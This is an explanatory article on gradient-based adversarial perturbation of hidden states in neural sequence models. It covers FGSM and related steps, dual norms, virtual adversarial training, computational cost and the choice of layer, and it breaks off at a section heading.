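# Fast gradient perturbation of hidden states in neural sequence models, and where its linear approximation fails

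## Hidden states and adversarial perturbations

A neural sequence model is a neural network that takes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the sound of an utterance, and outputs another sequence or a prediction. In between, it computes vectors, or lists of numbers, called hidden states. An adversarial perturbation of a hidden state is a small change to those numbers that harms the output as much as possible. Finding the exact worst change is usually infeasible, but it can be estimated quickly from a single gradient, the same kind of quantity used in training.

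### From a sentence to a loss

A model that translates French into English might receive the sentence "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a translation model of this kind.

A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For English and French, Vaswani and colleagues used a list of 32,000 tokens. Suppose the three French words and the question mark are one token each. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers that it learned in training, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position.

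The four vectors then enter the encoder, a stack of six layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between the tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer takes in four vectors and outputs four new ones, called hidden states. The word "faire" can mean "do" or "make", and its embedding is the same in every sentence, but its hidden state after six layers depends on the words around it.

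The decoder also has six layers and produces the English sentence one token at a time. Its hidden state at each position depends on the English tokens so far and, through cross-attention, on the encoder's final hidden states. A linear map turns the last decoder state h into one score for every token in the list, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities p = softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are learned weights.

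In training, the decoder receives the correct translation, shifted by one place, instead of its own predictions. This is usually called teacher forcing (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). At each position the model assigns a probability to the correct next token, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If "Why", "do", "this" and "?" get 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the loss is about 1.13. If a perturbation cuts the probability of "Why" to 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the loss rises to about 2.74.

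Because the correct tokens are fixed, the loss is a smooth enough function of the hidden states to differentiate. However, it measures only how probable one reference translation is. A perturbation can raise the loss by shifting probability to an equally good paraphrase, so a higher loss does not always mean a worse translation.

Most modern chatbots use a simpler decoder-only model, which drops the encoder and the cross-attention and puts the French sentence before the English one in a single sequence. According to *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an encoder-decoder model has separate attention modules for relations within the input, within the output and between the two, while a decoder-only model handles all three with one. In the usual decoder-only model, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the state at "Pourquoi" cannot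 depend on "faire". *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, still describes encoder-decoder models as standard in translation, summarisation and speech recognition, though decoder-only models have been taking over these tasks. Decoder-only models can also be adapted into encoder-decoders, as was done for T5Gemma 2, one of the models compared in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026).

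For decoder-only models, He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the hidden state of token t at layer l as

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l),

where a is the output of the attention step and m that of the feed-forward step. Each layer adds to a running vector instead of replacing it. That running vector is the residual stream, and it is where most recent work on language models applies its perturbations.

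### The maximisation problem

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It moves the weights against this gradient to lower the loss, and the new weights then apply to every sentence the model processes. Perturbation holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the hidden states, which gives the rate at which the loss on this one sentence changes as each coordinate of the states changes. Moving the states along this gradient raises the loss. For the four French tokens at one encoder layer, the gradient consists of 4 × 512 = 2,048 numbers.

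This second gradient takes almost no extra computation. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works backwards from the loss through the hidden states to the weights. It therefore already computes the gradients for the hidden states, which ordinary training uses only to compute the gradients for the weights.

The size of a perturbation is measured by a norm, a function that assigns a size to a vector. The Euclidean or ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared coordinates. The maximum or ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates. A change of 0.01 in each of 2,048 coordinates has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.45. A change to a single coordinate with the same ℓ2 norm has an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.45, which is about 45 times as large. A limit on one norm therefore permits quite different perturbations from a limit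 on the other.

A perturbation size such as 0.45 means little without knowing the length (norm) of the hidden state. Typical lengths differed by a factor of more than 500 between the models tested in *Steerable by Design* (2026), so the paper set the size of each perturbation as a multiple of the state's length.

With these pieces the problem takes a short form. Cut the model in two at the chosen hidden state. The first part, f, turns the input x into h = f(x). Everything after the cut is the downstream network, and L(h) is the loss that results when the downstream network starts from h, with the weights and the correct output fixed. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model in the same way. The task is then:

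maximise L(h + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, ε is the perturbation budget, and a δ that solves the problem is a worst-case perturbation. The vector h can be the state of one token or the concatenated states of all tokens at a layer. If the cut comes after the third encoder layer, the downstream network contains three more encoder layers and the whole decoder. If it comes at the last decoder state, only the linear map and the softmax remain. If the cut is inside the decoder, the encoder's output still feeds the later layers directly but is held constant.

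Deep networks rarely allow an exact solution, because L can be a complicated nonlinear function of δ within the budget. The usual shortcut is to replace L with its linear approximation around h, for which the best δ has a simple formula. The problem as stated is untargeted, meaning that δ only has to increase the loss, whatever output results. To produce a particular wrong output, an experimenter instead chooses δ to lower the loss for that output.

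The perturbed state h + δ need not be one that a real sentence would produce. Casper and colleagues point out that the map from one layer to the next does not generally reach every possible vector, so some perturbed states correspond to no input. A perturbation can therefore expose a failure that no user could trigger by typing.

### Why text drove researchers inward

In image recognition, there was little reason to perturb anything other than the input, because pixel brightness is nearly continuous and an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. *Seq2Sick* (2018), an early study of attacks on sequence-to-sequence models, says that images are much easier to attack than text because of this continuity. Recorded sound is similarly continuous.

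Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, because a token is an entry in a list and there is nothing between one entry and the next. Writing the token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else, doesn't help, since a vector with 0.98 in one place and 0.02 in another doesn't represent any token. Embeddings are vectors of real numbers, so one can compute a gradient with respect to an embedding and take a step along it. But only 32,000 points in the 512-dimensional space are embeddings of actual tokens, so the step will almost certainly end at a point that doesn't correspond to any token.

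One response is to use the gradient to choose a real word. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, compute the gradient of the translation loss at a word's embedding. From ten candidates that a language model rates as likely in that place, they choose the word whose embedding lies most nearly in the gradient's direction. Without such limits, the search produces nonsense. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), an unconstrained swap turns "Pourquoi faire cela ?" into "construisant faire cela ?", roughly "building do this?". Restricting the search to words with nearby embeddings replaces "Pourquoi" with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which is little better. Any reader will also notice a changed word, whereas a changed pixel goes unnoticed.

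The other response is to perturb the continuous embeddings or hidden states directly, without looking for a matching word. The maximisation problem then makes sense as written, and one backward pass gives a direction for the perturbation. In large language models, the practical reason for doing this, according to He et al., is that searching over token sequences for every training example takes too much computation. The experimenter gets no adversarial sentence to inspect, however, unless a further step decodes the perturbed vector into text.

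### From pixels to deeper layers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small for a person to see could make image classifiers misclassify images, and called the altered images adversarial examples. They found each example with a slow numerical optimiser. They also trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using adversarial examples made for the outputs of each layer as well as for the pixels. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with ordinary regularisation. Examples from the higher layers seemed to help most, though they called these observations preliminary.

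In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so tiny changes in thousands of coordinates can add up to a large change in the output. If so, a single gradient should be enough to find a damaging perturbation. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that near-linearity explains the vulnerability. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found more nonlinearity along the fast gradient direction than along random ones.

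Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed with Szegedy's earlier result on hidden layers, which came from a network with sigmoid units, whose outputs stay within fixed bounds. In networks with unbounded units, training on hidden-layer perturbations made the hidden values so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. They concluded that perturbing the input was usually better.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) extended these methods to sequences in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. At each step, a recurrent network computes its hidden state from the previous state and the current input. One can unfold this loop into a chain with one copy of the network per step, then differentiate it using the chain rule. The fast gradient sign method therefore works on recurrent networks too, provided that the inputs are continuous.

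Movie reviews are made of discrete words, so Papernot and colleagues were limited to a finite set of word embeddings. For each word they attacked, they computed the direction in which each embedding coordinate should move. They then searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose difference from the original best matched the signs of those movements. Changing about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71 was enough to reverse the classifier's verdict on all 2,000 reviews tested, which came from the network's training set. The changes were easy to notice. For example, the classifier no longer labeled "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" as negative after "Excellent" replaced "I". A second experiment used sequences of continuous numbers for both input and output, so it needed no dictionary, but the paper reports only examples from it.

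A month later, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, added the perturbation directly to the word embeddings of a recurrent classifier instead of searching for words. They trained the classifier to give the right answer despite the perturbation, and normalised the embeddings to stop them from growing until the perturbation no longer mattered, a problem Goodfellow had met in hidden layers. On the IMDB film reviews, a variant that also learned from unlabelled text cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random noise of comparable size helped less than the adversarial perturbations. Miyato and his colleagues presented the method only as a way to make the classifier generalise better, not as a defence, since an attacker could not enter a perturbed embedding as text.

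Embeddings are the first vectors inside a language model, and later work perturbed deeper ones. *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation* (Lee, Lee and Hwang, 2020) perturbed the decoder's hidden states in models for translation, summarisation and question generation. Casper and colleagues perturbed the residual stream of language models with up to seven billion weights.

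### Testing, training and making new examples

Researchers solve much the same maximisation problem for quite different reasons, and what counts as success depends on the reason.

One reason to perturb hidden states is to test how easily a model breaks. *Steerable by Design*, for example, reports an attack on language models whose output a user can steer toward a chosen concept. The attack subtracts a direction for that concept from the residual stream three quarters of the way through the model. The direction comes from comparing activations or from a simple classifier rather than from the gradient of a loss, but the attack still tests how large a change must be before the behaviour fails. The result applies directly only to someone who can edit the model's activations, which an ordinary user cannot do.

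Adversarial training uses the perturbation to improve the model. An inner step searches for a δ that raises the loss, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss at h + δ. The hidden-state attack need not be realistic for this purpose. Casper and colleagues say they are not worried about an attacker with access to the hidden states. They train against such attacks in the hope that the model will also avoid unforeseen failures, such as those caused by new kinds of malicious prompt, so they test the model for those failures.

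Perturbed states can also serve as training examples. Lee and colleagues shift the decoder states of a correct output by a small step that makes that output as improbable as possible, and call the result an imposter. They train the model to treat the imposter as wrong and to push its representation away from that of the source sentence. Miyato and colleagues compute their perturbation by the same formula, but train the model to give the same answer as it did before the perturbation.

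## The best perturbation under a linear approximation

The linear approximation of L works because a smooth function is almost straight in every direction very close to h. Write g for the gradient of L at h. The first-order approximation of the loss is

L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + g·δ,

where the dot product g·δ multiplies each coordinate of g by the matching coordinate of δ and adds up the results. The term L(h) is the same for every δ, so it drops out and leaves a much easier problem:

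maximise g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A formula solves this problem exactly, so the only error comes from replacing L with its linear approximation. That error depends on how much L curves within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the solution for a limit on the change to each pixel, and *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives it for a family of norms.

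### The dual norm

The best δ uses the whole budget, because if g·δ is positive and the size of δ is less than ε, scaling δ up increases g·δ. We can therefore write δ = εu, where u has size 1, and choose u to maximize g·u. This maximum is the dual norm of g, written here as ‖g‖′, so the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖′. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) proves this for perturbations of an input, and *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (Park and Lee, 2021) uses the same result for the hidden layers of image classifiers.

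For the usual norms, the dual norm is easy to compute. The ℓp norm of δ is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which is the sum of absolute values when p = 1, the ℓ2 norm when p = 2, and closer and closer to the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. Its dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other. This follows from Hölder's inequality,

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖q ‖δ‖p,

which *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) presents as a version of the more familiar Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. It puts a ceiling of ε‖g‖q on the predicted rise. What remains is to find a δ that reaches the ceiling.

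Lyu and colleagues find it with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for maximising a function under a constraint. At the best point on the boundary of the budget, the gradient of g·δ must point the same way as the gradient of the norm. The first of these is g itself. The second has coordinates proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1), each with the sign of δᵢ. So |δᵢ| must be proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), and scaling the result to size ε gives

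δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖q)^(1/(p−1)).

The sign function is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. Substituting this δ into g·δ gives exactly ε‖g‖q. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same vector, apart from the factor ε, as the one that makes the inequality an equality.

### One gradient, three steps

The exponent 1/(p−1) determines how the formula spreads the budget over the coordinates. Three cases cover most practical use.

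With an ℓ2 budget, the exponent is 1 and the step δ = εg/‖g‖₂ points along the gradient. With an ℓ∞ budget, the exponent is 0, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, giving δ = ε sign(g). This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With an ℓ1 budget, the exponent grows without limit, and the whole budget goes to the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient. The fast gradient method (FGM) is the general name for one full-budget step of this kind, although many papers use it only for the ℓ2 version. In their work on film reviews, Miyato and colleagues write the ℓ2 formula with a minus sign because their g is the gradient of the correct label's log-probability, and the loss is the negative of that log-probability.

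Suppose that a hidden state has three coordinates, with g = (3, −4, 0) and ε = 0.1.

| Budget | Best step δ | Dual norm of g | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.06, −0.08, 0) | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.1, 0) | 4 | 0.4 |

FGSM has the largest predicted rise here only because a limit of 0.1 on each coordinate allows a longer step. Its δ has a Euclidean length of about 0.141, and an ℓ2 step of that length has a predicted rise of 0.707. For a fairer comparison, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set the ℓp budget to n^(1/p) times the ℓ∞ budget, where n is the number of coordinates. If all coordinates of the gradient are of similar size, the predicted rise is then about the same for every norm.

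The directions still differ because the sign step ignores the size of each gradient coordinate, so it moves a coordinate that hardly matters as far as one that matters a lot. Maroñas Molano, Albiol Colomer and Paredes Palacios (2016), in *Adversarial Training with Ladder Networks*, preferred the ℓ2 step for this reason and found that it usually worked better for their image classifiers. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, also compared the two on MNIST. Test error was 0.71% after training with ℓ2 perturbations, 0.79% with ℓ∞ perturbations and 1.11% without either. These differences are small, on an easy dataset, and concern accuracy on clean images rather than resistance to attack.

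In a sequence model, h is often a matrix with one row per token, as in the notation of He and colleagues, and the budget can apply to the whole matrix or to each row. For film reviews, Miyato and colleagues join all the word embeddings into one long vector and scale its gradient once, so the words with the largest gradients move furthest. Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, scale each token's gradient separately, so every token moves by the full ε. Their step also solves the linear problem exactly if the perturbation's norm is defined as the length of its longest row. The predicted rise is then ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the lengths of its rows.

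All these steps work because they align with the gradient. For a random δ, the positive and negative terms in g·δ mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, and its typical size is ε‖g‖₂/√n for a step of length ε in n coordinates. The four French tokens have 2,048 coordinates, so a random step typically changes the linearised loss by about 1/45 as much as an ℓ2 gradient step of the same length, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

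For logistic regression, the linear approximation finds the true worst-case perturbation. This model chooses between two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, using the score w·h + b. Its loss depends on h only through the margin m = y(w·h + b) and falls as the margin grows, so the worst δ is the one that lowers the margin most. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, this is the FGSM step, −yε sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, this step with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. But the loss is a curved function of the margin, so ε‖g‖₁ does not give the exact increase in loss. Lyu and colleagues point out that the true worst case is difficult to compute even for linear regression with a matrix of weights.

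### The algorithm at a hidden layer

At a chosen hidden layer, the method takes the following steps:

1. Run the model on the input x as far as the loss, and store the hidden state h.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to h and stop there. The result is g.
3. Scale g into a perturbation, for example δ = εg/‖g‖₂.
4. Add δ to the stored h, and run only the downstream network from there to get L(h + δ).
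5. When training, backpropagate from this new loss to the weights and update them.

Testing a trained model requires only the first four steps. To produce a particular wrong output, one computes g from the loss for that output and subtracts δ instead of adding it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the middle steps with smaller moves. The formula is the same wherever the model is cut. For instance, *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) applies the FGSM step to the single vector that an encoder produces for a text.

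Step 2 takes less computation than a normal backward pass because it skips the weight gradients and stops at the cut. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025), which analyses a method that perturbs weights, counts the computation for passing the error down through the layers separately from the computation for the weight gradients. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, each of these two parts needs about as many multiplications as the forward pass, so skipping the weight gradients saves roughly half the work.

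Maroñas Molano and colleagues measure the added computation in layer operations. In a network with N layers, perturbing the state after layer l adds 2(N − l) operations, one backward and one forward for each layer after l. With 12 layers, perturbing the state after the ninth layer adds 6 operations, while perturbing the input adds 24.

Lyu and colleagues estimate that perturbing the input about doubles training time. Takase and Kiyono measured the slowdown on English-to-German translation, perturbing the embeddings of both the encoder and the decoder. Their smaller transformer processed tokens at 44% of its usual speed, and the larger one at a third. They estimate that one training run of the larger model costs about $1,800 on rented hardware. Perturbing deeper states should slow training less, because the extra passes cover fewer layers.

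One way to avoid the extra passes is to reuse old gradients. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) stores the gradients at each hidden layer from the previous batch of training examples and uses them to perturb the current batch. This adds almost no computation, but each example receives a perturbation computed for a different example. Park and Lee object that this perturbation may not be in the best direction.

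Park and Lee perturb the input and two hidden layers at once. One backward pass to the input yields all three gradients, so this takes about as long as FGSM on the input alone. Maroñas Molano and colleagues had pointed out that perturbing a lower layer changes the states above it, so the gradients already computed for the higher layers are no longer exact. Park and Lee show that the effects of small perturbations add up. To first order, the loss rises by the sum, over the perturbed layers, of each layer's budget times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient.

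Dropout also needs care. It sets a random selection of units to zero during training, so the downstream network computes a slightly different function on every pass. If step 4 draws a new selection, the perturbation is applied to a different function from the one whose gradient is g. Maroñas Molano and colleagues note that an exact calculation has to store the first selection and reuse it, which takes some extra memory.

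### Why training treats the perturbation as a constant

The perturbation δ depends on the weights because g does. Changing a weight therefore affects L(h + δ) both by changing how the network processes h + δ and by changing δ. The usual training update includes only the first effect. In their film-review paper, Miyato and colleagues leave out the second by computing δ with a constant copy of the current weights. The state h still depends on the weights below the cut, so those layers also learn.

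With FGSM, there is no gradient through the perturbation to leave out, because the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the update therefore can't account for how the attack will change when the weights change.

The ℓ2 step does have a useful derivative, but leaving it out has little effect as long as the linear approximation is good. The length of δ stays at ε, so a small change in δ must be perpendicular to δ, and therefore to the gradient g, since δ points along g. Such a change leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Including the derivative of the step would also require second derivatives of the loss, since δ already contains a first derivative.

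Experiments support this. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, estimated the missing term numerically for a related method. The term varied so sharply with the weights that it did not help training, and the model generalised better without it. Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbations that they could differentiate through, such as a scaled gradient, but these improved the model much less than FGSM did. They suggest that such perturbations may be easier to resist.

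### Training as a penalty on the gradient

Putting the best δ into the first-order approximation gives

L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + ε‖g‖′.

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradient. Training on perturbed states therefore favours weights for which the loss changes slowly around h. With an ℓ2 budget, the penalty is ε times the length of the gradient. With FGSM, it is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For g = (3, −4, 0) and ε = 0.1, these penalties are 0.5 and 0.7, the same as the loss increases predicted earlier.

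Treating δ = εg/‖g‖₂ as a constant is consistent with this result, because the derivative of g·δ with respect to the weights then equals that of ε‖g‖₂. Training therefore has the effect of a gradient penalty without computing the second derivatives that an explicit penalty would need.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the clean and perturbed losses, which halves the penalty. Applying the same rule at a hidden state gives the objective L(h) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the equivalence for any norm and supported it with experiments on image classifiers. They also identified the ℓ2 case with double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to make networks generalise better.

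Unlike a penalty on the size of the weights, which is the same for every example, this penalty shrinks when the model is confident and correct. In logistic regression, ‖g‖₁ equals ‖w‖₁ times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so an example with a wrong-label probability of 0.5 receives 50 times the penalty of an example with a probability of 0.01. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer's weights was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and left the network with more than 5% error on its training set.

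At a hidden layer, a model can also reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. Suppose training makes h ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller. The outputs stay the same, but the gradient with respect to h is ten times smaller, and so is the penalty. This explains why hidden values grew so large when Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of networks with unbounded units. If the budget is proportional to the length of h, this rescaling no longer reduces the penalty.

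### When the gradient gives no direction

When the gradient is zero, it gives no direction for the perturbation, and the ℓ2 formula divides zero by zero. This can happen at padding tokens, which fill short sentences out to a common length, if each token's gradient is scaled separately. The usual remedy is to add a tiny constant to the denominator. For one useful measure of damage, the gradient is always zero at the starting point, so adding a constant still doesn't provide a direction.

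Virtual adversarial training, introduced in the 2015 paper by Miyato and colleagues, uses this measure. It trains a model to keep its own prediction when a perturbation arrives, whether or not that prediction is correct. Because it needs no correct answers, it can learn from unlabelled data. The original method perturbs inputs, but the same mathematics applies to a hidden state h. The damage is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after the perturbation:

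D(δ) = Σ p(y | h) log [p(y | h) / p(y | h + δ)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. At δ = 0 they are equal, so D is at its minimum, and the gradient of a smooth function at its minimum is zero.

The first informative term is therefore the second-order one:

D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures the curvature of D at δ = 0. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best δ has length ε and points along u, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ₁. The predicted damage is ½ε²λ₁, and −u is equally good under this approximation.

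Finding all the eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of the number of coordinates. Power iteration is much faster. It starts from a random vector d of length 1, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of d that lies along u more than the other parts, so d turns toward u.

There is no need to compute H itself. The gradient of D is zero at δ = 0, so after a tiny displacement ξd it is approximately ξHd. A single backward pass therefore gives the product Hd, up to a factor that disappears in the rescaling. The full procedure with one iteration is:

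1. Run the model normally and store h and the prediction p(y | h).
2. Draw a random vector d of length 1.
3. Run the downstream network from h + ξd and compute the KL divergence from the stored prediction.
4. Backpropagate to the perturbation, which gives approximately ξHd.
5. Rescale this vector to length ε and use it as δ.

Suppose h has two coordinates and H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so the worst direction is (1, 0). If the random draw is d = (0.6, 0.8), the gradient in step 4 is ξ(6, 0.8), which has the direction (0.99, 0.13). With ε = 0.1, a perturbation along the original d produces a divergence of about 0.021. After one iteration, the divergence rises to 0.049, close to the maximum of 0.05.

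Miyato and colleagues used ξ = 10⁻⁶ in all the experiments in their 2017 paper. In the 16-bit number formats now common in training, rounding erases such a small change to a value near 1, so ξ has to be larger or the calculation more precise. The paper's algorithm leaves out the final factor of ε that its formula includes.

Iterations beyond the first brought no improvement. With 4,000 labelled examples from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the 2017 paper reports error rates of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% for one, two and four iterations. In a smaller network, using the random direction without any iteration gave an error rate of 18.56%, compared with 14.87% after one iteration.

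One iteration can be enough even though a random vector in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to u. This is partly because the Hessian of this divergence has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues for a classifier with C classes. The first multiplication removes everything in d outside the directions of their eigenvectors. With ten classes, at most nine directions remain, and with two classes a single iteration finds u exactly. A model that chooses among 32,000 tokens has no such small limit on the number of directions. Miyato and colleagues warn that some models and datasets may need more than one iteration.

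With k iterations, each weight update takes k + 2 backward passes, including the one for the ordinary loss. Training adds a penalty proportional to ½ε²λ₁, so halving the budget ε cuts the penalty to a quarter, compared with half for the label-based gradient.

In sequence models, Miyato and colleagues applied the one-iteration version to the joined word embeddings of their film-review classifier. *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021) perturbs a text model's attention scores, which determine how much weight the model gives to each word. Takase and Kiyono also trained their translation models to keep the same prediction under perturbation, and measured the change by KL divergence. But they took the perturbation's direction from the gradient of the loss on the correct translation. This gradient is not generally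 zero, so they needed no power iteration.

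## Which hidden states to perturb, and by how much

The formula for the step is the same at every layer, but the layer determines which later computations use the perturbed state, and therefore what a perturbation can damage. Layers also differ in the magnitude of their states, so the same budget ε is a larger relative change at some layers than at others.

### Where the perturbation enters

For the translation model of Vaswani and colleagues, the options compare as follows:

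| Place of δ | What reads the change | Downstream network |
|---|---|---|
| Source embeddings | All encoder layers, then the decoder through cross-attention | 6 encoder layers and the decoder |
| States after encoder layer 3 | The remaining encoder layers, then the decoder | 3 encoder layers and the decoder |
| Encoder's final output | Cross-attention in every decoder layer | The decoder |
| States after decoder layer 3 | The remaining decoder layers, at the same and later positions | 3 decoder layers, linear map and softmax |
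| Last decoder state | The prediction at the same position | Linear map and softmax |
| Attention scores in one layer | The weighted averages computed in that attention step | The rest of that layer and everything after it |

A change to the encoder's final output skips the encoder's layers but enters the decoder six times, because cross-attention in each of the six decoder layers reads the same vectors. It can therefore affect the probability of every English word. A change to a decoder state can affect only later words. Changing the state at "Why" can affect the probabilities of "do", "this" and "?", but not that of "Why" itself, which is predicted from an earlier position that cannot attend to the changed state.

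No attention follows the last layer, so each state there affects only one prediction. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses this case to define a prediction's safety margin as how far the last state can move before the next-token probabilities change too much. Moving the state by δ changes the token scores by exactly Wδ, where W is the output matrix, so only the softmax makes the problem nonlinear.

In a decoder-only model, a perturbation to one token's residual stream after layer l passes through all the layers above l, where attention spreads it to later tokens. *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (2024) measures this spread by shrinking one token's vector and recording how far the vectors at other positions move.

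The more layers a perturbation passes through, the more it can grow or fade. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small perturbation grew rapidly over the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added steering vectors, which push a model toward a chosen concept, to the residual stream. Their trace decayed exponentially over the following layers, and vectors added at a late layer had little effect on the output.

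*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports that later layers were much more sensitive to perturbation than earlier ones. In each of 72 cases, the experiment moved a hidden state toward the corresponding state for a clean input, using the same step length at six layers of one model. The output margin improved by an average of 0.023 at layer 40, 0.155 at layer 50, 0.465 at layer 54 and 0.417 at layer 56.

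The direction of the step may explain the difference. A steering vector is the same for every input, but the correction, like a gradient step, is specific to one example and one layer. The second experiment is therefore probably the better guide, although its steps repaired the output instead of damaging it.

### Perturbing attention

Attention scores are a much smaller target than hidden states, since one attention step over T words has only T scores. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so perturbing them can only change how the model mixes the existing word states. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the gradient's coordinates sum to zero and the ℓ2 step raises some scores while lowering others.

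In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) trained recurrent text models on such perturbations. They later extended the method to unlabelled text. Each model was bidirectional and used one attention step to combine its word states. On ten datasets, they compared the one-step ℓ2 perturbation of the attention scores with random noise on the scores and with perturbed word embeddings. The table gives F1 (a combination of precision and recall) for the two review datasets and accuracy for the question-answering task.

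| Training | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Questions needing two facts (bAbI 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.27 | 88.77 | 45.10 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 79.61 | 89.65 | 79.50 |
| Random noise on scores | 81.90 | 89.79 | 80.60 |
| Perturbed scores | 81.72 | 90.00 | 82.30 |

Random noise accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, and on the short reviews it did slightly better than the adversarial step. The gradient made a clearer difference to the correlation between attention weights and gradient-based measures of word importance. On the short reviews, this correlation was 0.652 after ordinary training, 0.531 with noise and 0.852 with adversarial perturbations. A variant that builds the perturbation from differences between the words' scores predicted best on nine of the ten datasets.

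Performance also depended little on ε when Kitada and Iyatomi varied it between 0 and 30, whereas large perturbations of the embeddings made the models worse. ε may have had little effect because a model can learn attention scores that lie far apart, which pushes the weights so close to 0 or 1 that a fixed change to the scores hardly moves them. The trained models did concentrate their attention on a few words. These results come from small recurrent models, and a transformer has many attention steps per layer whose effects could combine differently.

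Kitada and Iyatomi later found that the version for unlabelled text improved predictions even when that text came from a different source than the task's data.

### Sharing a budget among tokens

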